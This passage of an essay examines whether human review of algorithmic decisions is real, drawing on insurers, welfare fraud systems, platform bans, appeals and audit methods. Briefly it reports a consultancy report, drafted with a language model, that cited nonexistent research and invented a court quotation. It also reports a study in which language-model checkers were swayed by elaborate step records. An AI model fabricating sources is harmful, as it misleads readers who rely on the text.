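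The dispute is now before the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. The judge threw out several claims but let the patients sue for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over material including documents from its internal AI review board and records, back to November 2017, on the evaluation, pay and discipline of staff who recommended care. The company does not have to hand over the source code. UnitedHealth calls it a "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court left that question for later.

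The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing doesn't prove that the software or the targets caused the rise. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and expects it to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

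An organisation shouldn't measure reviewers by how closely they agree with the score. Giving up that measure has drawbacks, because agreement is easy to count and the insurer has a legitimate worry about waste. Ross and Herman acknowledge that for decades some nursing homes kept patients longer than necessary for the money. An insurer could still ask a case manager to explain unusually long stays, and have a second clinician examine a sample of long and short ones. That takes clinicians' time, and the results arrive weeks later than an agreement rate on a dashboard.

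### When disagreeing takes more work

Software that makes agreement the easier choice can turn review into approval even when nobody sets a target. In 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk asked questions, the software calculated the profile, and the profile determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, whom the system classed as furthest from finding work, could get very little.

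The ministry regarded profiling as a tool for clerks, who formally had the last word and could change the profile. They did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system. The foundation said the reasons included lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief in the computer's objectivity.

The profile stood unless the clerk changed it, so leaving it was easier, as with a block on access. If changing a profile takes ten minutes, a clerk who sees 30 people a day and disagrees with three of their profiles would spend half an hour changing them while others wait.

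The 0.58% rate of changes doesn't prove that clerks were rubber-stamping, since they would rarely change the output of an excellent tool either. The figure also excludes informal corrections. A clerk who wants a different profile may repeat a question until the answer produces it, which avoids the form but leaves a false answer in the record. Poland's government abandoned profiling in 2019 for a different reason. The Constitutional Tribunal had decided the year before that rules about the use of people's data for profiling belonged in a statute, not a ministerial regulation.

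The delivery platform can remove this pressure by leaving both buttons unselected and requiring written reasons whether the reviewer confirms a suspension or lifts it. If that adds two minutes to each of the 2,390 monthly flags, it takes about 80 extra hours a month, or roughly half of one full-time reviewer's hours.

### Savings that depend on removing the check

Public agencies in Australia and Michigan went further and took people out of most decisions. Both expected software to recover more money with less work.

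Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. The benefits agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Before the scheme, an officer investigated a discrepancy and could ask the employer for pay records. From 2016, the software instead sent the person a letter asking them to explain it. If they didn't, or no longer had the payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

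The calculation fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income for the other half while she receives benefits. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the software assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. She then appears to have hidden A$1,000 from the agency in each of the 13 fortnights she received benefits. An officer who rang her former employer would have found the mistake.

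The agency went from about 20,000 investigations a year to as many as 20,000 a week. By its own early figures, about one in five people who got a letter turned out to owe nothing once they had explained the difference. That understates the errors, because the agency counted people who never replied as debtors. Ministers defended the scheme by saying that the first letter only requested information and that people could correct the figures.

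In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaged income was invalid. It later agreed to refund about A$721 million on some 470,000 debts, and a royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. According to the commission, the scheme cost the government over A$500 million more than it saved. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

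Michigan's unemployment agency began using a similar system, MiDAS, in October 2013. It looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records, and could also spread earnings over weeks in which the person had not worked. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the person did not answer within days, the software could find them guilty of fraud without human involvement. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

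The agency stopped these automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed them:

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases | Share in which the review found no fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong. Human involvement seems to have helped, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Reviewers were still wrong nearly half the time, and a person with only an unanswered questionnaire to go on can't do much better. The agency refunded about $21 million and argued in court that claimants seeking damages had sued too late. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle.

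Both agencies treated people's failure to reply as evidence against them, and a rule against that would have prevented many of the errors. Such a rule costs money because someone has to investigate the people who don't reply, and the organisation has to deduct that cost from its projected savings. The organisation should also check a sample of cases by hand before launch. At Michigan's error rate, a sample of 30 would have contained about 25 wrong accusations, and one official could have discovered this within a couple of weeks.

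### Unequal blame

Even reviewers with no budget to meet can protect themselves by confirming a suspension. If a reviewer lifts the courier's suspension and the courier then cheats, the loss appears in the fraud team's figures next to the reviewer's name. If the reviewer confirms the suspension of an honest courier, the courier complains to a support desk or gives up, and usually nothing happens to the reviewer.

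The table gives each outcome a number for the blame that the reviewer can expect. The numbers are invented.

| | The courier cheated | The courier was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer confirms the suspension | 0 | 1 |
| Reviewer lifts the suspension | 100 | 0 |

Let p again be the chance that the courier cheated. Lifting the suspension carries an expected blame of 100p, and confirming it carries 1 − p. A reviewer who wants to minimize blame therefore lifts it only if p is below 1/101, or about 1%. In the earlier example, finding the closed bridge reduced the chance of fraud from 16.7% to about 2%. That clears the courier by any ordinary standard, but this reviewer would still confirm the suspension.

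This calculation follows the platform's rule for provisional restrictions, but counts the reviewer's own blame instead of the harm to the people involved. The elected bail judges behaved as the table predicts when they followed more recommendations to detain just before a vote.

The platform can change how much blame reviewers face for each kind of mistake, which telling them to be brave won't do. If the blame for a wrongful suspension rose from 1 to 20, a reviewer would lift any suspension with a chance of fraud below one in six. To raise it, the platform could charge the compensation for wrongly blocked couriers to the fraud team's budget and re-examine confirmed suspensions as often as lifted ones. Checking 200 confirmed cases a month takes 50 hours, a third of a reviewer's time. The platform should also promise not to punish reviewers who followed the steps but wrongly confirmed or lifted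 a suspension, or they will look for a new way to protect themselves.

Reviewers who confirm every flag may still be blamed eventually. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) introduced the term for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but in her analogy the human operator takes the blame, which protects the system and those who built it.

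One of her cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took this to mean the valve was closed, and much of the early blame fell on them. Another is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions that automation normally handled.

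The table describes the moment of review, while Elish's argument applies later, when errors become public. One wrongful suspension rarely brings anyone blame, so reviewers confirm the score. When thousands become public together, the organisation can point out that a person approved each one. Cigna's doctors signed its claim refusals, and when internal records leaked, ProPublica could name those doctors and count how many claims each had refused.

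An organisation that wants to keep review from turning into approval has to let reviewers report an excessive caseload before it leads to a scandal. A reviewer with 80 cases and time for 30 should be able to return the other 50 as "not reviewed", and any provisional restrictions in those cases should lapse. The organisation will lose some money to fraud on those days, but it will also know that it is short of reviewers.

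### Loss of skill

The pilots of flight 447 illustrate a slower pressure, in which people lose the ability to do the work without the software. The clearest recent evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which studied four Polish centres that had begun using software to spot growths during bowel examinations. It looked only at examinations that doctors carried out without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards.

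That is a fall of about a fifth within months, among experienced doctors. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. The study also concerns a visual skill, and it is a guess that the skill of questioning a fraud score fades in the same way. The child welfare workers in Allegheny County had at least learned their job before they had a score. A platform that hires reviewers today will probably never have them learn the job without a score unless it plans to.

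It could do so by withholding the score altogether in one case in 20. That is about 120 flags a month, and since someone has to review them anyway, this adds little work. New reviewers could spend their first weeks on these cases.

### Scores that drift from their purpose

A reviewer can also apply a score correctly, but to a decision it wasn't designed for. The ICO noted that many developers of recruitment software had not designed or marketed their suitability scores for making decisions. Its later evidence from employers suggests that they are using the scores to make decisions anyway.

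The same thing can happen without anyone changing the software. nH Predict based its estimates on how long earlier patients stayed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who researches bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that length of stay is "not some biological variable". It also depends on whether patients have family to help them, an accessible home and money to pay for more days. If poor patients left early because they couldn't pay, the software would predict that people like them need less care. naviHealth said its database included information on location and "social vulnerability", but declined to give details. Even if an estimate reflects how long patients usually stay fairly well, it may be a bad guide to when a particular patient can safely go home.

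The delivery platform would make this mistake if it began offering the best shifts to couriers with low fraud scores. Nobody would set a threshold or raise a flag, so no case would reach a reviewer, and honest couriers with high scores would lose income without learning why. To prevent this, the platform can write down what each score is for and require a new test, with its own sample of cases, before any team uses a score for something else. The test would delay the new use by some weeks and cause an argument with the team that wants the score.

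### Reviews drafted by language models

Requiring reviewers to write reasons is useful partly because reasons are hard to write without reading the file. A language model removes that difficulty because it can turn a score of 83 and a route log into three polished paragraphs arguing for suspension, which the reviewer only has to sign.

There is little evidence yet on how this affects decisions about individuals, but a related failure occurred in 2025. The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the system that automates welfare penalties in Australia, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Its published report cited research that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from the court ruling on Robodebt. After a university researcher noticed the errors, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model, corrected the report and agreed to repay part of its fee. The government department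 said that the report's substance and recommendations were unchanged.

That report covered a whole system, and the professionals who wrote it knew the public would read it. A reviewer's reasons for suspending one courier get far less scrutiny, and the courier may be the only person who checks them.

Platforms will still want to use language models, because writing reasons takes time. A fairly safe way is to have the model collect the road closures, the messages and the other couriers' routes, with a link to each original. The reviewer then writes the finding before seeing any draft. This saves search time but not writing time. A platform that wants to save both should compare reviews done with and without a model's draft, using cases whose correct answers it already knows, and measure how often reviewers sign a wrong draft.

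## Telling the person and hearing the appeal

The courier is often the only person who can spot a mistake in a reviewer's reasons, and can do so only if the platform sends them. To answer a suspension, the courier needs to know:

- which events the platform relied on, and when they happened;
- which rule it applied to them;
- what part the score played;
- who decided;
- how long the suspension lasts;
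- how to contest it, and who will read the appeal.

Suppose that on the Friday when the bridge was closed, the reviewer checks an old list of closures, finds nothing and suspends the account. The platform could send this notice:

> We have suspended your account because of unusual activity that breaches our terms of service. If you think this is a mistake, please contact support.

Or it could send this one:

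> We have suspended your account until 20:00 on Sunday. On Friday, between 18:42 and 19:01, you rode 4.4 km when the shortest route on our map was 3.0 km. Clause 7 of your contract forbids lengthening a route to raise your pay. The long route raised your fraud score, so our software flagged the ride. Dana Reis, a reviewer, then decided the case based on the ride itself. She found no road closure and no message from the customer. You can appeal by replying here or calling 555 0142 and telling us why you took this route. A different reviewer will answer by 22:00 tonight. Your route log is attached.

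In the first notice, "unusual activity" could refer to the route, a new phone or a customer's complaint. The most useful part of the second notice is the sentence saying what the reviewer looked for, because it lets the courier see that the reviewer didn't know the bridge was closed. Without that sentence, the courier might assume that the platform knew about the closure and suspended them anyway.

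The second notice takes little work to produce. Software can copy most of it from the incident record, which already lists the distance separately from the accusation, and the reviewer adds a sentence on what she checked. Some platforms won't want to name their reviewers, because an angry courier might look them up. A staff number would be enough, as long as the platform can trace it to one person.

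### What the law requires

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too great a risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and claimed the rest was a trade secret. According to a court in Vienna, the information she received suggested her credit was good. She won a ruling against the company in October 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce it.

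More than five years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that she, like anyone subject to a solely automated decision, had a right to have the company explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. The Court reasoned that people can't contest a decision effectively if they don't understand why it went against them.

A company can fail this test by disclosing too much as well as too little. An expert in CK's case wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula and the value it gave CK for each factor. The Court held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is an adequate explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company might instead tell people how much different data would have changed the result.

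That right applies only to solely automated decisions, so it is of limited use to a courier whom a human reviewer has suspended. Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive also covers decisions that software only supports. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect and name a contact person with whom the courier can discuss the facts. The courier can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

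If an appeal takes two weeks and the suspension ends on Sunday, a successful appeal can bring only back pay and a corrected record. The platform should therefore set itself a deadline of hours for deciding appeals.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform that suspends a user's account over what they posted to state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automation and how to appeal. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. The article doesn't stop software from imposing the original suspension, whereas the Platform Work Directive requires a human to make the first decision.

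The word "supervise" is vague enough that a platform could claim one employee supervises a queue in which software drafts thousands of refusals. The Act also exempts most small companies from these complaint rules. The Act probably wouldn't help the courier anyway, because it concerns information that users provide rather than how a courier rides.

### Meta's account bans

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about content. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) was its first ruling on the permanent loss of an account. The case concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta banned him in 2025 and later referred the case to the Board. Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) explains that the company's values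 of safety, voice and dignity conflicted in this case.

The Board upheld the ban on 4 June 2026 but criticised how the process had treated both the journalist and the account holder. Meta had not reviewed the threats promptly, and it acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The delay also gave the account holder fewer chances to change his behaviour. Meta had restricted his account ten times before the ban, but each restriction only stopped him from broadcasting live, which had little to do with the posts. Instagram has no temporary suspension for breaking its rules, so the next step was a permanent ban.

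The rules were also hard to follow. One Meta page lists five strikes as the threshold for a possible 30-day posting ban, and another lists ten. Someone who received a notice citing "our policy on repeated violations" could read both pages and still not know whether Meta had applied it correctly.

The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, most of them from users complaining about their own bans. These users alleged that Meta gave no reason or a wrong one, or that it refused appeals within moments, apparently without human involvement. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said strangers had taken over their accounts. In the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), one American user describes losing an Instagram account of more than 15 years following copyright complaints.

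These are allegations from people who chose to write in, and the Board treats them as anecdotal. Someone whom Meta had rightly banned for abusing children would also have reason to deny it, in much the same words as someone wrongly accused. A notice that names only the policy gives neither of them anything specific to answer. A platform can't send an illegal image back to the user, but it can give the date and time and say whether the image was in a post or a private message, which could help to show that someone else was using the account.

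The Board set out good practices for all social media companies. Among other things, it wants them to:

- keep the reasons and the appeal options available to users after a ban;
- disclose what part automation played, and whether a government asked for the ban;
- let users explain in writing why a decision is wrong;
- give priority to human review in borderline cases, above all when a single violation leads to a ban;
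- publish the number of bans, broken down by rule and by region.

The Board points out that an appeal achieves nothing if the same software repeats the decision with the same information. But its proposal on human review is weaker than Article 20(6), which covers every complaint. If software decides which cases are borderline, someone it wrongly classes as an obvious offender may never get a human review.

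MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that Meta welcomed the decision, noted that the Board had upheld the ban, and promised initial responses to the "recommendations". The Board made no formal recommendations, however, because the case was a pilot. McConnell, a Board member, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the Board does not yet have a mandate to take such cases regularly. He gives Meta credit for an AI assistant that helps users see why Meta removed their content and how to appeal, though such an assistant can pass on a reason only if somebody recorded one.

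Meta made a different kind of mistake in October 2026, when it removed the accounts of activists from the "No Kings" movement as they prepared for nationwide protests against President Trump's policies. Its spokesman apologised and blamed an automated action triggered by a spike in "reading" behaviour, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). The activists were unlikely to guess that cause themselves. They had national press coverage to draw attention to the mistake, and the journalist had contacts inside Meta. A courier usually has neither press coverage nor contacts inside the company, and so depends on the appeal.

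### What reversal rates can show

Some services publish how many appeals succeed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gives figures for account bans in *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026, updated July 2026). Kieran Maynard has added up what very large online platforms reported under the Digital Services Act. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers reviews by the centre, an independent body to which EU users can take disputes with social media platforms.

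| Decisions appealed | Period | Appeals | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: account bans | July–December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| Anthropic: account bans | July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| Anthropic: account bans | January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |
| Very large platforms: complaints decided internally | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 17.7 million, some only in part | 39.1% |
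| Facebook: removed content, reviewed by Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025–March 2026 | 341 | 187 | 55% |
| Instagram: removed content, reviewed by Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025–March 2026 | 167 | 78 | 47% |
| TikTok: removed content, reviewed by Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025–March 2026 | 83 | 41 | 49% |

The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed internally since the Act came into application. This figure is lower than Maynard's and covers a longer period. Most of these figures are the companies' own, and they mix very different decisions. A deleted photograph is easier to judge than a pattern of behaviour across an account, so the table doesn't show that Anthropic bans people more accurately than Facebook removes posts.

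Even for one service, a low reversal rate can mean either that few appeals came from honest people or that reviewers missed most of those that did. Suppose two platforms each receive 1,000 appeals and reverse 30, a rate of 3%. On the first, only 30 appeals come from honest people, and careful reviewers find all of them. On the second, 600 come from honest people, but hurried reviewers find only 30 and leave the other 570 people suspended.

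A rising rate of successful appeals is just as ambiguous. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose from 1.45 million to 11.4 million, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. More of the bans may have been wrong, or Anthropic may have become better at finding the wrong ones. An independent reviewer could distinguish between these explanations by rereading a random sample of the appeals Anthropic refused.

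The figures also leave out everyone who never appealed. Anthropic received about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in the first half of 2026. Many of the other users may have had no defence or been running automated accounts they could easily replace. But people also give up because they don't understand the notice, can't find the form or expect nobody to read their appeal. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes a user who did not appeal after a human reviewer found that a profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders broke Meta's rules. It is the second account case the Board has taken, and it reached the Board only because Meta referred it.

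If couriers appealed as rarely as Anthropic's users, appeals could not make up for a poor first review. In the earlier staffing example, 778 couriers remain suspended after one careful review, and 398 of them are honest. At the same 3.5% rate, about 27 of the 778 would appeal. Even if all 27 were honest and won, 371 honest couriers would stay suspended.

Small details of the appeal process affect who appeals. According to Anthropic's help page, banned users have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. That works for most people, but not for someone who has lost control of the account. A work platform should also offer a telephone number and let a union or friend appeal on a courier's behalf. Huq's worry about who appeals is another reason to keep the notice short.

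### Keeping secrets from cheats

Platforms have reason not to explain everything. The label in the courier's record applies to any route more than 25% longer than the shortest. If the platform followed the Court's suggestion exactly, it might tell the courier that a ride of 3.7 km would not have triggered the label. A dishonest courier could then ride 3.7 km on every 3.0 km delivery and collect 23% more distance pay.

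The model notice leaves that limit out, with little loss. The courier, honest or not, already knows everything it contains about the ride. The platform can also make the comparison vaguer, such as "the software would not have flagged the shortest open route", which shows the courier what counted without giving the exact limit. A court might still order a fuller explanation if the decision were solely automated.

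Secrecy also gives the platform only limited protection against fraud. A fraudster with ten accounts can lengthen the routes by 5% on one, 10% on the next and so on, and see which ones the platform flags. They may lose an account with each test, so secrecy does slow them down. But an honest courier has only one account and no reason to experiment, so they go longer than the fraudster without knowing what triggers a flag.

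A useful notice is harder to write when the evidence comes from another person. If a customer reports that a courier threatened them, the date and the words used may reveal who complained. The courier still needs to know the substance of the accusation, even if the platform has to leave out the address and the exact time.

Money-laundering law sometimes requires secrecy. In the EU, a bank that reports a customer's transactions to the authorities as suspicious must not tell the customer about the report or a resulting investigation. If the bank also freezes the account, the customer will notice, so the bank can confirm the freeze and ask for documents, but it may be unable to give the reason.

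Banks could limit the ban's effect by explaining every freeze unrelated to such a report, such as one caused by a mistyped address. But customers would then learn to take an unexplained freeze as a sign that the bank had reported them. That gives banks an incentive to be equally vague with everyone, which hurts customers who only need to correct a clerical error. A reasonable minimum for everyone would be confirmation of the freeze, a list of documents that might help, and access to someone outside the bank's fraud team.

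That person could see the full file, including what the customer may not see. The Court of Justice of the European Union required something similar in CK's case: a company that claims secrecy has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much to pass on. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case. The ruling concerns trade secrets and other people's data, so it doesn't settle what a bank may disclose under money-laundering law. A delivery platform could voluntarily let an independent reviewer see the score, the limits and any complaint, and ask the courier the questions that need an answer.

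An independent reviewer can do little without the material needed to judge the appeal. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts, but the platforms sent it the relevant content in fewer than 150. They sometimes claimed they couldn't find it, or sent only the short description from the user's profile. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could examine. That rate may not apply to the rest, since the platforms determined which files it saw.

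An outside review can work when the platform does send the content. A TikTok user in Romania disputed a suspension for hate speech in March 2025. TikTok sent the post to the centre in May. The centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group and recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the strike, which TikTok did.

If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default. It did so 7,378 times across all types of dispute, which was 72% of its decisions. These rulings aren't binding, though, so a user can win and remain banned. The centre's decisions took an average of 65 days, which is too long for someone who needs the account to earn a living.

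The platform therefore needs a deadline for sending the file to an independent reviewer, with a consequence for missing it. The courier's suspension could lapse if the file hasn't arrived within a day. That would be reckless if a user had threatened to kill someone, but the platform could keep that user's account in the read-only mode that the Oversight Board suggested for Instagram. The user could still read messages and download photographs while the platform looked for the file.

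## Testing whether the human decision is real

So few people appeal that a platform can't rely on appeals to expose a reviewer who approves everything, so someone has to test the review itself. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to do this. An auditor can work through a checklist, asking for example whether reviewers have been trained and whether a stop button exists, or run an experiment to see whether reviewers notice and override bad outputs. A checklist takes little effort, but a platform can pass it while its reviewers approve every flag. An experiment needs people who know how to design one, and its result may not hold for another team or a new version of the software.

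Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when the checklist gives unclear results. That is too lenient for decisions that stop someone's income, because a platform that rubber-stamps scores can still have clear paperwork. The checklist is still a good first step, since a platform that fails it doesn't need the more demanding experiment.

### Authority and time

The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions, examines several common assumptions, including that reviewers have the authority to decide and the means to override the system. To check whether reviewers can actually lift a suspension, the auditor should read their job description, then log in with an ordinary reviewer's permissions and try to lift the suspension on a test account. If the job description says reviewers can do this alone but the software requires a manager's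 approval, the job description is wrong.

Throughput targets can also take away reviewers' authority to override scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires that throughput metrics not harm the careers of reviewers who override. To check this, the auditor can compare the appraisals of reviewers who override often with those of reviewers who rarely do.

A human decision is only possible if reviewers can lift a suspension, but having that power is little proof that they use it. Clerks in Poland had the right to change a jobseeker's profile and hardly ever did. A platform can also write a good procedure the week before the audit, so the auditor should ask for the version in force six months earlier.

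The next check is how long reviewers spend on each case. The software should log when a reviewer opened a file, which records they looked at and when they decided. Very short times, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds per refusal, are strong evidence that the review wasn't real, although three minutes may be enough for a reviewer who finds the bridge on the city's list of closures. Long times are weak evidence of a real review, because a reviewer may leave a file open without reading it. The list of opened records is harder to fake, but a reviewer who knows about the log can click through all of them.

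The auditor should calculate review times separately for confirmed and lifted suspensions, because an overall average can hide how little time reviewers spend on the cases that matter most. Suppose reviewers spend 19 minutes on each of 1,831 suspensions that they lift and two minutes on each of 559 that they confirm. The average is 15 minutes, which looks like careful work, even though reviewers spend only two minutes on the case of each person who loses their income.

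### The limits of the override rate

The override rate, the share of flags that a reviewer overrides, can identify the worst reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing its flags.

An auditor can learn very little from an override rate above zero. Of the platform's 2,390 monthly flags, 400 are right and 1,990 are wrong. A careful reviewer who rejects 90% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones makes 1,791 + 40 = 1,831 overrides, a rate of 76.6%, and leaves 360 cheats and 199 honest couriers suspended. A reviewer who rejects 76.6% of flags at random, without opening a file, has the same override rate but leaves about 94 cheats and 466 honest couriers suspended.

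Comparing the override rate with the software's error rate doesn't show whether the human decision is real. The random reviewer could override exactly 83.3% of the flags, matching the share that are wrong, and would still suspend about 333 honest couriers along with 67 cheats. A target also gives reviewers a reason to lift whichever suspensions are easiest to lift until they reach it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise warns that a high correction rate need not mean good oversight, and recommends combining such figures with a close reading of individual cases.

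Comparing reviewers is somewhat more useful. If the software assigns cases at random, a reviewer who overrides 20% while colleagues override 75% needs a closer look. But similar rates don't show that the reviewers are all judging well, because the bail judges who outperformed the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did worse.

### Telling cases apart and saying yes

The override rate depends on both how well a reviewer can tell right flags from wrong ones and how ready the reviewer is to say yes. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

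The theory supposes that each file leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Files on cheats arouse more suspicion on average than files on honest couriers, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer confirms every suspension above a certain level of suspicion. The distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). The position of the cut-off is the *criterion*, c. If H is the share of right flags that the reviewer confirms and F is the share of wrong flags that the reviewer confirms, then

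d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the area under the curve lies below that point. Similarly, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

The careful reviewer confirms 90% of correct flags and 10% of incorrect ones, so d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56, and c is 0. A hasty reviewer who confirms 90% of correct flags and 50% of incorrect ones has a d′ of 1.28 − 0, or about 1.28, and a c of −0.64. A negative c means that the reviewer leans towards confirming.

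| Reviewer | Right flags confirmed | Wrong flags confirmed | Override rate | Cheats suspended | Honest couriers suspended | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 76.6% | 360 | 199 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Random | 23.4% | 23.4% | 76.6% | 94 | 466 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Hasty | 90% | 50% | 43.3% | 360 | 995 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Careful but harsh | 97% | 26% | 62.0% | 389 | 519 | 2.56 | −0.64 |

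The harsh reviewer tells cases apart as well as the careful one, so doesn't need training in reading maps. The platform should find out why this person is so afraid of lifting a suspension. The hasty reviewer needs more time or better records. If the platform only told the hasty reviewer to be more lenient, until c reached 0, the number of honest couriers suspended would fall from 995 to 519, but 64 more cheats would avoid suspension.

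The formula assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, which may be false. It also fails if a reviewer confirms all or none of one kind of flag, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds half a case to the count and one case to the total, so that 40 out of 40 becomes 40.5 out of 41. Because d′ doesn't reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does, an auditor should always report H and F beside it.

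An experiment on language models shows why both measures are needed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by five models that were checking other models' work on compliance tasks. The evidence against a wrong answer was always visible, and the models caught nearly all the errors. But when the work came with a more elaborate record of its steps, some of the models rejected more correct answers. Counting only the errors caught would have missed this change. The experiment is not evidence about human reviewers.

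### Seeded cases

An auditor can't calculate H or F from ordinary cases, because nobody knows for certain which flags are right. The auditor therefore places *seeded cases*, which have known right answers, among the real ones. Old cases whose right answers became known later are a good source, with the names and dates changed. Somebody has to answer the reviewer's questions as the courier, and the software has to prevent the decision from affecting any real account.

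Suppose the reviewers get 200 seeded wrong flags and confirm 20 of them. The error rate is 10%, and its standard error is

√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200) = 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. Doubling that gives the usual margin of about four points, so the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%. Halving the margin would take 800 cases.

The test is large enough to assess the team but too small to rank individual reviewers. If four reviewers split the 200 cases equally, each gets 50, and one who makes five mistakes could have a true error rate of about 4% to 21%. Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes in 30 cases could have a true error rate of nearly 10%.

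The test also needs some correct flags, or a reviewer who lifts every suspension will get full marks. A test used at many airports has the opposite flaw, because a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%. Software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport noticed 88% of these images. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. To measure false alarms as well as misses, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* gave 124 screeners a separate test of 128 images, of which only half contained a prohibited item.

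Seeded cases can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T that appeared on only 10% of screens. When the researchers added 50 screens with feedback, most containing a T, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens without raising more false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the added screens worked by making the target seem more common, and that they helped mainly when the added targets resembled the real ones.

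Reading a case file is very different from searching for a letter, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, if a platform seeds mostly closed-bridge cases, its reviewers may get better at spotting closed bridges but not faulty satellite positions. In that case, the test results will overstate how well they catch errors in general. The auditor should vary the kinds of error and keep the usual mix of right and wrong flags, which means adding about 40 right flags to 200 wrong ones. At 15 minutes each, the 240 cases take 60 hours, a tenth of the four reviewers' combined monthly hours, so the platform has to spread them out or pay for extra time.

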